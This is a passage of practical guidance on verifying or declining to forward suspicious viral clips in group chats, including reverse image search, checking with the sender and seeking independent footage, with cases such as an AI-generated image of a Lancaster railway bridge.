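Waiting takes the least effort. Full Fact corrected the Albanian protest clip a day after it appeared, and correcting the video of red lights near Lakenheath took five days. Chatbots and search engines also give better answers once a correction is online. Alexios Mantzarlis said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that people often miss fakes they could have recognised if they had paused. If a clip warns of danger nearby, it is better to call the emergency services or check their announcements than to wait, because the danger matters more than whether the video is real.

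Asking the sender "where did you get this?" takes one message. If they reply with a link, the group can see the date, comments and corrections that forwarding removes. If they only have another forwarded copy, the group at least learns that nobody there knows where the clip came from. No trial has measured how often the question gets a useful answer. Checking an account's history can also help. Tal Hagin told PolitiFact (2026) that he has seen accounts change their identity to suit the latest crisis.

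Searching for a still from the clip is the best-justified check, because a single copy from before the event disproves the caption. It takes some effort, especially on a phone, so members can save it for clips they are about to forward. If the search finds nothing, they should say only that, and not treat it as a sign that the clip is AI-generated.

Looking for independent footage of the same event protects real clips from being wrongly doubted, as well as exposing false ones. Journalists located the Minab school by matching eyewitness videos with satellite images, which they could not have done by studying the disputed picture alone. Kamali and colleagues describe a simpler case. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped the trains and inspected the bridge, which delayed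 32 services but settled the matter without anyone having to analyse the image. Group members who can't inspect a bridge themselves could ask someone who lives beside it whether it looks damaged.

As the corridor video showed, the other footage has to match the clip's building or street, not just the disaster in its caption.

Nobody will be able to verify most clips. Not forwarding them works equally well against recycled footage and AI-generated clips, and it does no harm to a genuine video, because other people will have filmed the event and news organisations will show it. It also avoids wrongly telling people that a real video is fake. If someone in the chat asks about a clip, a member can accurately reply, "I couldn't find out where this is from." Based on the Indian evidence, a plain reply like that may do about as much as a link to a fact-check.
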